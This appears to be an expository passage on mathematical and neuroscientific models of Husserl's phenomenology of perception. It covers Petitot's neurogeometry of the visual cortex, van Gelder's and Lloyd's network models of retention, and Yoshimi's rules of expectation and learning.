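This rule covers expectations that depend on what she does, but not those that are vague about what she will find. At the edge of her visual field, the formula requires the colour just outside the field, which she hasn't seen yet. Modelling a vague expectation would require a set of possible changes or a probability for each, and Yoshimi's rules for expectation are one attempt to supply this.

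If protention is a derivative, the direction in which the images actually go next, it also follows that people always expect what happens, and the woman could never be surprised to find stone behind the back door. A modeller might instead use the direction in which the images have been changing up to now. This expectation can be wrong, for instance when the eye suddenly stops, but it amounts to expecting everything to carry on as before. To represent surprise, a model needs one vector for the expected change, another for the actual change, and some way of learning the first.

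The last difficulty is technical. Suppose a visual field is dark on the left and has brightness 1 on the right, and the edge between them moves at 1 degree per second. After *h* seconds, the old and new images differ by 1 across a band *h* degrees wide. Mathematicians usually measure the size of such a difference by squaring it, adding up the squares over the field and taking the square root, which here gives √*h*. The average rate of change is this divided by the time taken:

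√*h* / *h* = 1/√*h*.

The rate is 10 when *h* is a hundredth of a second and 100 when *h* is a ten-thousandth. It grows without bound as *h* shrinks, so the path of images has no derivative. Adding up the differences without squaring them keeps the rate at 1, but the change is concentrated in a spike that gets taller and narrower as *h* shrinks and does not converge to any function.

This is common. In *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) studied the families of images produced by moving or rotating simple objects, and found that they are not smooth. This matters in practice when lining up two pictures of the same scene. Newton's method, a standard technique, uses the derivative to estimate how far to shift one picture, and Wakin and colleagues conclude that it won't work in general. A version that starts at a coarse scale and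 moves to finer ones does work.

Blurring the images makes the derivative exist. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* illustrates this with pictures of a teapot from different camera positions. The more the pictures are blurred, the more smoothly they change with camera position. If the moving edge fades out over *w* degrees, its rate of change is 1/√*w*, which is about 3.2 for a blur of a tenth of a degree and about 32 for a thousandth. Blur suits the description, since nobody sees perfectly sharp edges, and it agrees with Petitot's remark that the visual field varies in resolution. But it also makes the strength of the protention depend on how much blur the modeller chooses.

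Petitot seems to have known that something was wrong, because when he writes Husserl's differential as a formula, he adds in brackets "if one can give it a meaning". His gluing maps offer a better solution. An edge that moves at 1 degree per second has that velocity however sharp it is, so a map from places at one moment to places at the next can have a derivative even when the path of images doesn't. On this version, protention is an expectation about where the things now in view are going. Like the maps for the letters, this version leaves out what is about to come into view.

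### Van Gelder on hearing a tune

The views come one after another, so BCDE can be glued to ABCD only if some trace of ABCD remains. This depends on retention, which Petitot mentions only briefly. In *Wooden Iron*, his chapter of the 1999 book, Tim van Gelder tries to explain what retention is. The title comes from Husserl, who worried that the phrase "perceived past" sounded as contradictory as "wooden iron".

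Van Gelder gives the example of a listener who has reached "-kee" in "Yankee Doodle" and already hears it as part of a tune. Husserl took the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong to hold that a further act at the end surveys the whole series of notes. Husserl answered that people hear a melody as a melody while it is still playing.

Van Gelder looks for retention and protention in a neural network called Lexin, which Sven Anderson and Robert Port built to recognise patterns of sound. The activity of all its units at a given moment is one point in a state space. Each sound has its own attractor, a point the state moves towards while that sound lasts. When the sound changes, the state turns towards a different attractor. The network recognises a pattern if its state passes through a region that only familiar patterns can bring it to.

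A much simpler system shows how a state can depend on the past. Let *x* be a number that starts at 0. A high note moves *x* halfway to 1, and a low note moves it halfway to 0. The notes low, high, high take *x* to 0, 0.5 and then 0.75. The order high, high, low takes it to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.375, so the final state depends on the order of the notes as well as which notes they were. In binary, 0.75 is 0.110, and its digits list the three notes from latest to earliest, with 1 for high and 0 for low. Each note counts half as much as the one after it, so the tenth most recent makes a difference of less than 0.001.

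Van Gelder identifies retention with the location of the present state in the state space, since that location depends on what the system has heard. Protention is the same location, considered as the starting point for what the system will do next. The primal impression is the way in which the current sound is changing the state. He goes through the properties that Husserl gives retention and finds that nearly all of them fit. Retention belongs to the present, reflects how long ago something happened, varies continuously and reaches back only a limited way. The exception is Husserl's claim that retention is a kind of perception, which van Gelder rejects as a mistake. (Varela's model of time-consciousness, in the next chapter, is a close alternative.)

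Petitot and van Gelder both use a direction of change, but Petitot calls it protention and van Gelder calls it the primal impression. Petitot takes the derivative in a space of images and van Gelder in a space of network states, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, if the same mathematics can represent either of two things that Husserl distinguished, a good fit with his vocabulary is weak evidence for a model.

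Location is also a less faithful record than van Gelder suggests when he says that it stores the exact way in which the pattern unfolded. In the simple system, a high note followed by a low one leaves *x* at 0.25, but so does a single high note that breaks off after about two fifths of its length. A network with many units can keep more histories apart, but a test is needed to show which ones. The account of protention is weaker still. With no more notes, *x* stays where it is, which does not resemble waiting for "Doo-", and a system has expectations about a tune only if it has learned the tune.

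Van Gelder thinks that Husserl's point about melodies also counts against models that work like digital computers. The models he has in mind store the whole sound in a buffer and analyse it afterwards, which resembles the view that Husserl attributed to Meinong. He admits that a computer could begin its analysis at once, though he thinks this does not fit the approach naturally. But a program can easily update *x* after every note, so the argument counts only against models that wait for the end of the tune.

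### Lloyd's objection

The philosopher Dan Lloyd is sympathetic to van Gelder's approach but thinks it leaves out what Husserl wanted to explain. In a 2004 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*, Lloyd points out that the epoché excludes the real past along with the rest of the objective world, so showing how that past affects a system's present state doesn't explain retention. An explanation has to show how a past experience, "the prior Now in all its richness", is present now as past.

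The objection is convincing. A kettle on a hob that someone keeps switching on and off behaves much like the simple system, since its temperature depends on when the hob was on and for how long. But the kettle doesn't experience the earlier heating as past. Rick Grush, another philosopher working on these models, makes a similar complaint. He says that if van Gelder and Varela were right, "every physical system in the universe would exhibit Husserlian retention". Van Gelder could answer that he is talking only about systems that recognise patterns, but he doesn't explain how recognition could account for the experience of the past.

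Lloyd's proposal uses a network that copies the state of its inner units at each step and feeds the copy back to them at the next. He trained one on random beeps, each followed by a "boop" after a fixed delay, until it could predict when the boop would occur. He then trained a second network on the states of the first network's inner units, and it could recover the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the previous inner state. Lloyd compares these to the primal impression, protention and retention, but does not claim that the networks are conscious.

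This gives a richer trace than a single location needs to contain, but his objection applies to it as well. An outside observer can work out the second network's earlier state from its present one, just as anyone who knows binary can work out the earlier notes from 0.75. But this doesn't make the earlier notes present to *x* as past.

The same problem affects Lloyd's work on brains. He trained programs to put brain scans in the order they were taken, and they did well even with scans from an unrelated study. He concluded that something in brain activity encodes elapsed time. Klincewicz (2011), in *Neural correlates of temporality*, replies that the scans record blood oxygen, not experience, and that the brain may encode elapsed time without the person being conscious of it. Lloyd acknowledges the second possibility. Klincewicz adds that the brain regions Lloyd picked out become less active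 when people concentrate on a task, although people are still conscious then and still experience time passing.

Grush's model comes closer than van Gelder's to including the past as past, because the system represents some events as earlier than others. At each moment, it represents a short stretch of events, from about a tenth of a second ago to about a tenth of a second ahead, and it can revise the earlier part. This would explain an illusion in which people receive five quick taps at the wrist, five further up the arm and five at the elbow, but feel them as evenly spaced along the arm. The second tap feels further up than the wrist, even though no tap has yet landed beyond the wrist. On Grush's account, the system first places the tap at the wrist and then moves it, and people remember only the revised version. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if the system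 represents events this way, it doesn't follow that the experience itself has this structure.

Lloyd may dismiss the real past too quickly. *Consciousness, Time, and Memory* notes that Husserl, unlike many of his present-day followers, denied that anyone could retain something they had not previously experienced. This is another problem for van Gelder. If someone set *x* to 0.75 by hand, the system would be in the same state as if it had received the notes low, high, high. If retention were only a matter of location, the system would then retain a tune that nobody had played. So Husserl's retention does depend on history, specifically a history of experiences, which neither the kettle nor *x* has.

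## From Petitot's geometry to the visual cortex

Petitot looked for a neural counterpart to his geometry in the primary visual cortex, or V1. This area at the back of the brain is the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, and neuroscientists know it unusually well. Finding a neural process that realises a model of experience was the last step of the route the 1999 editors recommended. Petitot set aside time and bodily movement and worked on edges in still images. The bundle model takes the jumps in colour as given, so he first needed a procedure for finding them in an image.

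### Drawing edges at the lowest cost

An eye or a camera supplies a noisy brightness value for each place. Taking derivatives amplifies the noise, so looking for steep changes in brightness turns up many edges that nobody sees. Petitot (1998), in *Modèles morphodynamiques de segmentation spatiale*, says that the visual system must turn this signal into a geometrical object. He mentions more than a thousand algorithms for segmentation, which means dividing an image into regions with clean borders. The one he treats as basic comes from a 1989 paper by the mathematicians David Mumford and Jayant Shah.

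Let *I* be the image and *W* the window it fills. A segmentation consists of a set of edges *K* and a simplified image *u*, which varies smoothly except on *K*, where it may jump. (*K* has nothing to do here with felt movements.) Mumford and Shah give every such pair a cost:

*E*(*u*, *K*) = ∫<sub>*W*−*K*</sub> |∇*u*|² d*x* + ∫<sub>*W*</sub> (*u* − *I*)² d*x* + length(*K*).

The first term adds up the squared steepness of *u* away from the edges, and it is zero if each region has one uniform shade. The second measures how far the simplified image departs from the real one. The third is the total length of the edges, and minimizing it keeps them few and smooth. Any one term is easy to reduce to zero if the others are allowed to grow, so the best segmentation is the one with the lowest total. A modeller can also weight the terms, for example by raising the weight on edge length to keep only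 the main outlines or lowering it to bring out detail.

A long strip whose brightness jumps by *a* at one place shows how the compromise works. An edge on a strip is a point, so each edge adds a fixed amount *c* to the total. With an edge at the jump, *u* can match *I* exactly on both sides, and the total is *c*. Without one, *u* has to change smoothly from one level to the other, and the total is at least *a*²/2. An edge therefore lowers the total only if *a* is greater than √(2*c*). If *c* is 2, a jump of 1.9 is smoothed away and a jump of 2.1 becomes an edge.

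This removes two difficulties with the bundle model, in which *K* included jumps too faint to see and left out climbs so steep that anyone would see an edge. Smoothing out a very steep climb raises the formula's value nearly as much as smoothing out a jump, so the climb counts as an edge too. Husserl said that the gap between neighbouring qualities must be "not too small". Once someone has chosen *c*, the formula determines the minimum gap, but nothing in Husserl's description helps to choose *c*.

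Mumford also interprets *E* probabilistically, as −log *p*. The segmentation with the lowest *E* is then the most probable one, on the prior assumption that images consist of fairly uniform regions with simple outlines. Petitot identifies this assumption with Husserl's contrast between fusion and separation, and he calls both information processing, or interpretations of the signal. That goes beyond Husserl's text. The woman looking at the house sees a wall that ends at a corner, and she isn't aware of any signal from which to infer the wall.

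Petitot derives a model of filling-in from the first term. He shows that reducing this term step by step makes brightness spread according to the same heat equation as a smell, except that *t* measures coarseness instead of time. If a modeller drops the second term over a hole in the data, such as the eye's blind spot, brightness flows in from the rim. Petitot adds that cells with bell-shaped receptive fields could carry out this blurring, so the process is plausible for a brain.

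Unfortunately brightness also flows across edges, and in Petitot's pictures three rounds of blurring leave hardly any outlines. Jitendra Malik and Pietro Perona proposed a remedy in 1990:

∂*I*/∂*s* = div(*g*(|∇*I*|) ∇*I*),

where *s* is again a scale and *g* falls from 1 towards 0 as the image gets steeper. With *g*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *x*²), brightness spreads at 99 per cent of the full rate where the steepness is 0.1 and at 1 per cent where it is 10. Jean-Michel Morel and his colleagues went further and let brightness spread only along lines of equal brightness, never across them. Petitot tried their method on a geographical image, and most of the outlines survived. A few broke down, as at the Strait of Gibraltar, because converting the colours to greys had weakened the contrast there.

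Textures require a different method. Suppose a cloth has stripes one millimetre wide on its left half and three millimetres wide on its right. People see a border between the halves, but it cannot be located from jumps in brightness, which occur at every stripe, or from average brightness, which is the same in both halves. Wavelet analysis measures how strongly an image varies around each place at each of several scales. On this cloth, fine variation is strong on the left and coarse variation is strong on the right. Petitot suggests segmenting the image by these strengths instead of by brightness, which would give the cloth a single border down the middle.

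He also lists remaining problems. Where three edges meet, they form angles of 120 degrees in the optimal solution, as in soap films. In most images they meet in a T, because the outline of a nearer object cuts off the outline of one behind it. This matters more for a model of Husserl's phenomenology than for image processing, since a T often lets a person see that the farther object continues out of sight.

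Kanizsa's triangle raises a different problem. The figure consists of three black discs with a wedge missing from each, and people see a white triangle whose corners fill the wedges. If the wedges are slightly too wide for straight sides, the sides appear to bulge outwards. Choosing the shortest edge across each gap can't explain the bulge, because that edge is straight whatever the direction of the visible edges it joins. A modeller therefore needs a geometry that includes direction as well as position.

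### Lifting a curve into the cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found around 1960 that many cells in V1 respond to an edge only if it has a certain position and orientation in the visual field. The position (*x*, *y*) and the slope *p* describe such a preference. Petitot therefore models V1 as a bundle with the visual field as its base and a copy of the possible orientations at every place. He calls this approach neurogeometry. He compares Husserl's system of places in the visual field with retinotopy, the orderly mapping of the retina onto the cortex.

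The real cortex is a sheet, with no third dimension for orientation. The preferred orientation changes smoothly across it except at isolated points called pinwheels, which Moiseev (2026) illustrates with a diagram in *The Visual Cortex as a Contact Manifold*. Over a full circuit of a pinwheel, the preferred orientation turns through 180 degrees, which returns it to where it began. (Moiseev gives 90 degrees, but that would turn horizontal into vertical.) In macaque monkeys, a full cycle of orientations spans about half a millimetre to a millimetre of cortex, according to *Relationship between functional structures and horizontal connections in macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2025). So where the model places all the orientations at one point, the cortex has a small patch of cells that also differ slightly in position.

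A curve in the visual field activates cells that match both its position and its slope. The curve *y* = *x*²/2 has slope *x*. At *x* = 1 its height is 0.5 and its slope is 1, or 45 degrees, so the matching cell is at (1, 0.5, 1). At *x* = 2 the matching cell is at (2, 2, 2), and its preferred orientation is about 63 degrees. These cells form a curve in three dimensions, called the lift of the original curve.

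Most curves in the three-dimensional space are not lifts of anything. Take the same positions, but at each one choose the cell that prefers horizontal edges, which gives (*x*, *x*²/2, 0). These cells would respond to a row of short horizontal dashes arranged along a parabola, and such dashes do not join up into an edge. A lifted curve has to satisfy

d*y* − *p* d*x* = 0,

so that its third coordinate is always the slope at which the first two are moving. This is the **contact condition**, and the allowed directions at all the points together make up a **contact structure**. For the lifted parabola, d*y* and *p* d*x* are both *x* d*x*, so the condition holds. For the dashes, *p* is 0 while d*y* is not (except at the bottom of the curve).

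A driver faces the same constraint, because a car can steer as it rolls forwards or backwards but cannot slide sideways. The driver can still manoeuvre it into any position, facing any direction. Similarly, some allowed path joins any two cells in the model. Mathematicians call a geometry sub-Riemannian when it measures length only along allowed paths.

### Illusory edges as shortest paths

In 1999 Petitot and Tondut, in *Vers une neurogéométrie. Fibrations corticales, structures de contact et contours subjectifs modaux*, applied this to Kanizsa's figures. The edges of two wedges fix a position and a slope at each end of the gap. Petitot and Tondut propose that the illusory edge is the curve whose lift is the shortest allowed path between those two points. If the edge has the height *f*(*x*), the simplest way of measuring the length of its lift is Pythagoras's theorem in three dimensions:

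∫ √(1 + *f*′(*x*)² + *f*″(*x*)²) d*x*.

The *f*″ term makes turning expensive, so the path changes direction gradually.

For gentle curves one can work out the answer by hand. Let the gap run from −*L* to *L*, and let the edge enter with a small upward slope *m* and leave with slope −*m*. The shortest path rises to *m* tanh(*L*/2) in the middle, whereas an arc of a circle rises to *mL*/2. When *L* is 1, the heights are 0.46*m* and 0.50*m*, which would be hard to tell apart. When *L* is 2, they are 0.76*m* and 1.00*m*. Doubling the figure's size from *L* = 1 to *L* = 2 should therefore make the bulge about 1.65 times as high if it follows the shortest path, compared with twice as high for a circular arc.

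Petitot and Tondut present their model as a variant of the elastica, the shape of a thin springy strip held at both ends, which Berthold Horn and David Mumford had already used to model missing edges. In Horn's version, which counts only bending, the elastica keeps its shape when enlarged, so measurements at two sizes could distinguish it from Petitot and Tondut's curve. Measurements at one size would not be enough, because the modeller has to choose how much weight to give turning relative to length, and adjusting that weight can match a single measured bulge.

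Using the slope as a coordinate causes problems with steep edges. Turning an edge by one degree changes *p* by about 0.017 if the edge is nearly horizontal and by about 0.58 if it is tilted at 80 degrees. A vertical edge has no slope. The formula above would predict a triangle that changes shape as someone turns the page. Petitot and Tondut dealt with this partly by restating their model in terms of groups of transformations.

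Giovanna Citti and Alessandro Sarti built their model of 2006 on such a group. Sarti credits Citti, a specialist in sub-Riemannian geometry, with making the mathematics clear. They replace the slope with the angle θ, so the contact condition becomes

sin θ d*x* − cos θ d*y* = 0,

and they measure length in a way that stays the same when someone shifts or rotates the whole figure. They also complete surfaces as well as single edges, by letting activity spread along the allowed directions and sharpening it after each step.

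Citti and Sarti later worked with Petitot to include cells' preferences for scale. Citti and Sarti (2023) extend the construction to more complex arrangements of cells, noting that families of cells in the visual cortex also respond to colour, curvature, movement and depth. *A Metric Model for the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex* derives distances between cells from their receptive profiles, the patterns of light and dark each cell responds to, without assuming any mathematical group. For a standard mathematical family of profiles, these distances are close to those of Citti and Sarti, which is partial evidence that the geometry comes from the cells and not from the modellers.

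### The wiring of V1

If V1 implements the contact structure, its long sideways connections should link cells whose preferred positions and orientations could fit one smooth edge. William Bosking and colleagues (1997) examined these connections in tree shrews, small mammals with well-ordered orientation maps. They first used optical imaging to map the orientation preferred by each part of an animal's V1. They then injected a tracer, biocytin, at one spot and later sliced the cortex to see where the labelled nerve fibres had formed boutons, the swellings at which they contact other cells. They used the pattern of blood vessels to align the bouton locations with the orientation map.

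About 58 per cent of the boutons more than half a millimetre from the injection site lay where the preferred orientation was within 35 degrees of that at the injection site. The figure would be 39 per cent (70 of 180 degrees) if orientation made no difference and all orientations were equally common. The fibres also reached farther, and formed more boutons, along the line in the visual field that matched the preferred orientation. Cells that prefer horizontal edges thus connect mostly to similar cells to their left and right, and less to those above and below.

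That is good evidence for straight edges. Petitot (2017) writes in *Functional architectures II* that connections of this kind implement the contact structure "to a first approximation". Curved edges require something more specific. Suppose one cell prefers horizontal edges, and the line from it to a second cell rises 15 degrees above the horizontal. A circle that leaves the first cell horizontally and passes through the second has a slope of 30 degrees there. If the connections follow circular arcs, the second cell should prefer 30 degrees. If they join cells with the same preference, it should prefer 0. Bosking and colleagues counted preferences within 35 degrees of each other as similar, so their criterion doesn't distinguish the two cases.

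*Statistical structure of lateral connections in the primary visual cortex* (2011) returned to the tree shrew data to settle this, but only four of the original ten cases could be recovered. The amount of co-circularity (arrangement along a common circle) varied widely between them, and the paper suggested that V1 may also contain connections with the opposite arrangement. Four cases are too few to decide much, but the finer prediction has less support than the rule that like connects to like.

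According to *Neural field model to reconcile structure with function in primary visual cortex*, that rule holds for many cells in cats, tree shrews and monkeys, but inhibitory cells and cells in the cortex's fourth layer connect regardless of orientation, and researchers disagree about cells near the centres of pinwheels. The paper also discusses a finding that is harder to reconcile with the model. When an animal sees a small oriented pattern, voltage-sensitive dyes show activity spreading sideways through V1, far beyond the cells that the pattern stimulates directly. This activity is selective for orientation near its source but not farther out, where the model needs it to be.

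A simpler explanation for the wiring is that cells which fire together strengthen their connections, a common view that the 2025 macaque paper mentions. Objects mostly have smooth outlines, so cells that prefer aligned edges will often fire together and become connected. The contact structure would then be a neat description of connections the cortex learned from visual experience, and it could be roughly right even if the brain contains no exact rule.

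### Finding a path among scattered patches

David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess (1993) showed people pairs of displays, each containing 256 small striped patches, most of them at random orientations. In one display of each pair, twelve of the patches lay along a hidden winding path, and people had to say which display contained it. They could do this when the gaps between patches were much wider than the patches, and when each patch's orientation differed from the next by as much as 60 degrees, provided that the patches pointed along the path.

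When the experimenters turned the patches so that they lay across the path, people were much worse at seeing it. Neighbouring patches were still just as similar in orientation, so similarity cannot explain why the path had been visible. The equation d*y* − *p* d*x* = 0 requires each patch to point towards the next, and the turned patches no longer did. Field and colleagues concluded that the visual system links neighbouring elements by a local rule, which they called an association field. Petitot counts their result as confirmation of his geometry, and it is his best evidence because the result could easily have contradicted it.

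People who find the path still see twelve separate patches, with no edge in the gaps between them. The experiment therefore supports the contact condition as a rule for grouping, but it does not establish whether shortest paths also predict the edges of Kanizsa's triangle.

### Tests with edges that are not there

Rüdiger von der Heydt, Esther Peterhans and Günter Baumgartner (1984) recorded from single cells in alert monkeys while the monkeys viewed figures in which people see illusory edges. Cells in V2, the visual area after V1, responded to these edges as they did to real ones, and changes to the figure that weakened the illusion for people also weakened the response. Cells in V1 did not respond to the illusory edges. Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen (2001) found V1 responses to illusory squares, but the responses began about 100 milliseconds after the figure appeared, roughly 30 milliseconds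 later than in V2.

This order suggests that V2 completes the edge and sends the result back. A defender of the model could move the geometry to V2, where many cells also prefer particular orientations. But Bosking and colleagues did their tracing in V1, so it would no longer be direct evidence for how the brain completes a triangle.

Other researchers have used the geometry to model visual illusions. In the Poggendorff illusion, a slanting line passes behind a bar and its two visible ends look out of line. *Geometrical Optical Illusion via Sub-Riemannian Geodesics in the Roto-Translation Group* (2020) treats illusory contours as shortest paths in a version of Citti and Sarti's space where the image itself alters the distances. *A cortical-inspired sub-Riemannian model for Poggendorff-type visual illusions* (2020) builds the same geometry into equations for the activity of groups of neurons,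 and reproduces the misalignment more strongly than earlier versions. Both papers rely on computer simulations. Letting distances depend on the image also makes it easier to fit a model to whatever people see, so a convincing test would fix all the constants using one set of figures and then predict how far viewers misplace the line in others.

### What Husserl's descriptions contributed

The evidence favours a model of early vision in which position and orientation are represented together and smooth continuation matters. Very little of that model depends on Husserl. The mathematician William Hoffman had described the visual cortex as a contact bundle in 1989, ten years before Petitot and Tondut's paper. Mumford and Shah were working on computer vision, and Kanizsa was an experimental psychologist. Field and colleagues started from "good continuation", a principle that the Gestalt psychologist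 Max Wertheimer had set out in 1923.

The distinction between fusion and separation is the closest link to Husserl's text, and Petitot acknowledges that Husserl took it from his teacher Stumpf. Petitot is right that Husserl described the distinction with great care, but perceptual psychologists already had it from Stumpf, who also taught Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, two founders of the Gestalt school.

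Psychology corrects Husserl's description in one respect. In 1907 Husserl held that an edge requires a jump in quality, but the shortest-path model produces an edge without one, from the positions and directions of other edges. A philosopher who favours mutual constraint between phenomenology and science could welcome this correction, though here only the science constrains the phenomenology.

Husserl's additions to Stumpf mostly concerned the hidden sides of things and the movements that would reveal them. Someone looking at Kanizsa's figure sees a triangle in front of three discs and takes the discs to continue, whole, behind it. The hidden parts of the discs belong to the horizon of what that person sees. The shortest path supplies the triangle's edge, but not its position in front or any expectation of what would appear if someone slid the triangle away. These models also don't include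 eye movement. Petitot's geometry of kinaesthesis might have given neuroscientists something that psychology had not, but the work on V1 does not test it.

### Activity in V1 without experience

Even a perfect match between the model and V1 would not show that activity in V1 is enough for someone to see an edge. John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees (2005) showed people striped discs tilted in one of two directions and used a mask to make the tilt invisible, so viewers could only guess it. A computer program could still tell the two tilts apart from brain scans of V1 more often than chance. Cells that prefer the right orientation at the right place can evidently respond without the person seeing that orientation.

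Damage to V1 usually destroys conscious sight in the corresponding part of the visual field, so activity there is normally necessary for conscious sight, or nearly so. Programmers also use this kind of sub-Riemannian geometry to restore damaged pictures, and nobody supposes that their computers see the missing parts. Petitot's model has no variable that differs between a visible tilt and a masked one. A rule that assigns conscious states to brain states, like the function Yoshimi proposes, would have to give different results in those two cases, so it would need to include more of the brain than V1's orientation cells.

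## Yoshimi's rules of expectation and learning

Petitot's model of the visual cortex leaves out people's expectations about the hidden parts of things. Yoshimi built his formalism out of such expectations. In *Husserlian Phenomenology* (2016), he tries to unify a large part of Husserl's work with a few dynamical laws, in under a hundred pages.

In the chapter *The basic idea and other preliminaries*, Yoshimi introduces the laws with the metaphor of a model of the world that experience "moves through". The woman walking around the house has such a model, and what she experiences at each place depends partly on what she expects to find there.

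### What a person knows, sees and does

Yoshimi sets out two rules in *The formalism*. Under the **expectation rule**, a person's expectations depend on what they know, see and do. Let *B* stand for the woman's background knowledge, *s* for what she sees now and *m* for the movement she is about to make. In this shorthand, she expects

*E* = *f*(*B*, *s*, *m*).

Changing any of the three can change what she expects. If a friend has told her the back of the house is blue, she expects blue instead of white. If the front wall is curved, she expects the side wall to curve too. If she walks left instead of right, she expects to see a different side. Unlike Petitot's protention, which had only one direction at each moment and could never be wrong, *E* can differ for every movement she might make and can be mistaken.

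Under the **learning rule**, her background knowledge changes when what she sees next fulfils or frustrates her expectation. If she sees *s*′, her knowledge becomes

*B*′ = *g*(*B*, *E*, *s*′).

Finding solid stone behind the back door changes *B* a great deal, while finding the windows she expected changes it only a little, though she now knows what she had taken for granted. Either way, *B*′ replaces *B* in the expectation rule, so what she has just seen affects all her later expectations. Yoshimi had partly formalized this in *Two dynamical themes in Husserl* (2012), where he describes the underlying structures as developing gradually over a person's life.

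### Trail sets

A trail is one path around a thing, together with how the thing would look along that path. A person's **trail set** contains all the trails that fit her expectations of the thing. Suppose the woman has seen only the front of the house, and each of the other three sides could have zero, one or two windows without surprising her. If no other detail matters, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions of the hidden sides fit her expectations, and each version gives a trail for every route she might take. If her friend mentions that the back has two windows, 9 versions remain.

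Husserl described the horizon as vague within limits, and the trail set represents both the vagueness and the limits. Albarracin, Yoshimi and colleagues give the example of an oak, for which some trails show more branches at the back and others fewer, but none shows a sign nailed to the trunk. These researchers define the set by what would not surprise the viewer, which differs slightly from what the viewer expects. The woman doesn't expect exactly two windows at the back, but they wouldn't surprise her, so only a definition based on surprise clearly includes all 27 versions.

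Yoshimi then uses a "supervenience function" to connect a thing's trail set with how a person sees it. How the person sees the thing supervenes on the trail set, meaning that it cannot change unless the trail set does, so two people who see the house differently must have different trail sets. Yoshimi uses the same name for his map from brain states to conscious states, but here the function's inputs and outputs both belong to phenomenology.

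A reddish spot on the white wall shows why this is plausible. A stain will shift across her visual field when she turns her eyes, whereas an after-image from a bright lamp will stay in the same place in her visual field. The spot could look much the same at this moment either way, but whether she sees a mark on the wall depends on which of these she expects. Gregory (2018) similarly argues that seeing something as a cube is closely linked to implicit expectations about how it would look from other viewpoints.

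Yoshimi makes the stronger claim that how people expect a thing to look *determines* how they experience it. Attention makes this doubtful. The woman can stand still and attend first to the door and then to the roof. Her experience changes, but how she expects the house to look from elsewhere apparently doesn't. Yoshimi could count a shift of attention as a movement, but the function would then depend on more than how she might walk around the house.

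### Husserl's vocabulary in the new terms

The rest of the book uses these functions to restate Husserl's main concepts. In *Intentionality*, Yoshimi associates adumbration, fulfilment, frustration and "partial intention" (the part of an experience directed at one aspect of a thing) with features of the expectation and supervenience functions. Fulfilment can naturally be read as a match between *E* and *s*′, and frustration as a mismatch. An adumbration is then one look along a trail, and it presents the house only because other looks would follow.

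*Horizon theory* distinguishes three meanings of Husserl's word "horizon". The first is the woman's sense of the rest of the house, which is part of her experience as she stands there. The other two are counterfactual structures, which concern how she would expect the house to look if she moved in various ways. The distinction is useful because she is aware of the house as having a back, but she is hardly aware of 27 versions of it.

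In *Constitutive phenomenology*, Yoshimi treats constitution as the relation between the experience of a thing and the trail set that determines it. He also recognises constitution as a process of construction over time, which depends on the learning rule. This leads to genetic phenomenology, the part of Husserl's later work on how structures of experience develop out of earlier ones. *Genetic phenomenology* describes a "cascade" in which the person's partial intentions, the adumbrations, the horizons and the constitution of the object all change when background knowledge changes.

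In a lecture from the 1920s, published in English as *The phenomenon of expectation* (2001), Husserl calls the future a "more or less prefigured horizon" and refers to "laws of the formation of expectation", much as Yoshimi does. But he adds that the future presupposes the unities of experience rather than creating them, which is a problem for Yoshimi's account. Yoshimi can answer that a trail set isn't the future, since the woman will take only one of its routes and her expectations come from what she has already learned. Still, if she must see one house before she can expect *its* other sides, those expectations can't be what first makes her see one house.

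Yoshimi supports his unification with word counts. A team in Japan had counted philosophical keywords in seventeen volumes of Husserl's collected works. In *Textual analysis*, Yoshimi groups terms into five families (intentionality, constitution, horizon, motivation and genesis) and tracks their average frequency over Husserl's career. The counts can show whether the concepts belong to one period or recur throughout, which matters for presenting them as parts of one theory. They aren't evidence that Husserl connected the concepts as the functions do. They also combine uses that Yoshimi separates, since he finds three senses of "horizon" and, in *Motivation*, several concepts of motivation.

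### A hall that looks orange

Albarracin and colleagues report that Yoshimi formalized the learning rule with Bayesian statistics, in which evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose the woman opens the front door expecting white walls, and the hall looks orange. The numbers here are only illustrative. Before opening the door, she gives orange walls a probability of 0.05. If the walls are orange, the chance that they will look orange to her is 0.99. If they are white, it is 0.02, because a sunset might be colouring them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the walls are orange becomes

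(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.0495 / 0.0685 ≈ 0.72.

If the hall had looked white instead, the probability of orange would have fallen from 0.05 to about 0.0005. So she also learns from fulfilment, but it changes her belief much less than frustration does.

Suppose the trail set includes any look with a chance of at least 0.1. Outside the door, the walls had a 0.93 chance of looking white and a 0.07 chance of looking orange, so only white was in the set. After the first look, the chances for a fresh look are 0.28 for white and 0.72 for orange, so the set contains both. Now suppose she turns on the hall light and the walls still look orange. If this counts as an independent look with the same chances of error, the probability that they are orange rises to 0.99. White then has a 0.02 chance at the next look and drops out of the set.

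With a cutoff of 0.05 instead of 0.1, orange would have been in the set from the start, and the hall would not have surprised her. A look can also be unlikely without being surprising. Someone equally ready for any of a thousand shades of white gives each shade a chance below 0.001, far less than the 0.07 for orange, but none of them would be a surprise. The modeller must therefore decide how finely to sort the looks before applying any cutoff, and Husserl's descriptions don't settle that.

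### Laws of experience or a scheme for any learner

Philosophers had formalized Husserl before, often with logic. In the "California approach" that *To the Things Themselves* describes, they study forms of experience by applying tools from semantics to the language people use to report it. The report "I see a house" has the same form before and after the woman discovers what is behind the door, but Yoshimi's rules represent the difference between the two experiences. The rules also connect concepts that readers of Husserl often discuss separately. For example, anyone who says that the woman's knowledge has changed must also say how the change affects her horizon.

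The rules are so general that *f* and *g* could be almost any functions. Many mobile robots run a program that keeps a map giving each small square of floor a probability of being blocked. The program predicts the next sensor reading from the map, the latest reading and the next movement, then updates the map by Bayes' rule when the new reading arrives. Such a robot satisfies both of Yoshimi's rules, but hardly anyone thinks that it experiences the floor. In this general form the rules are not sufficient for experience, though they might still be necessary.

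Active inference is equally general. In this framework, an agent predicts its sensory input, then revises its beliefs or acts to reduce the mismatch. In 2022 Albarracin and colleagues translated Yoshimi's account into active inference. They matched background knowledge to stored probabilities, and trail sets to sequences of observations that would cause little mismatch. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024) reuses the mapping but connects trail sets with the agent's habits instead.

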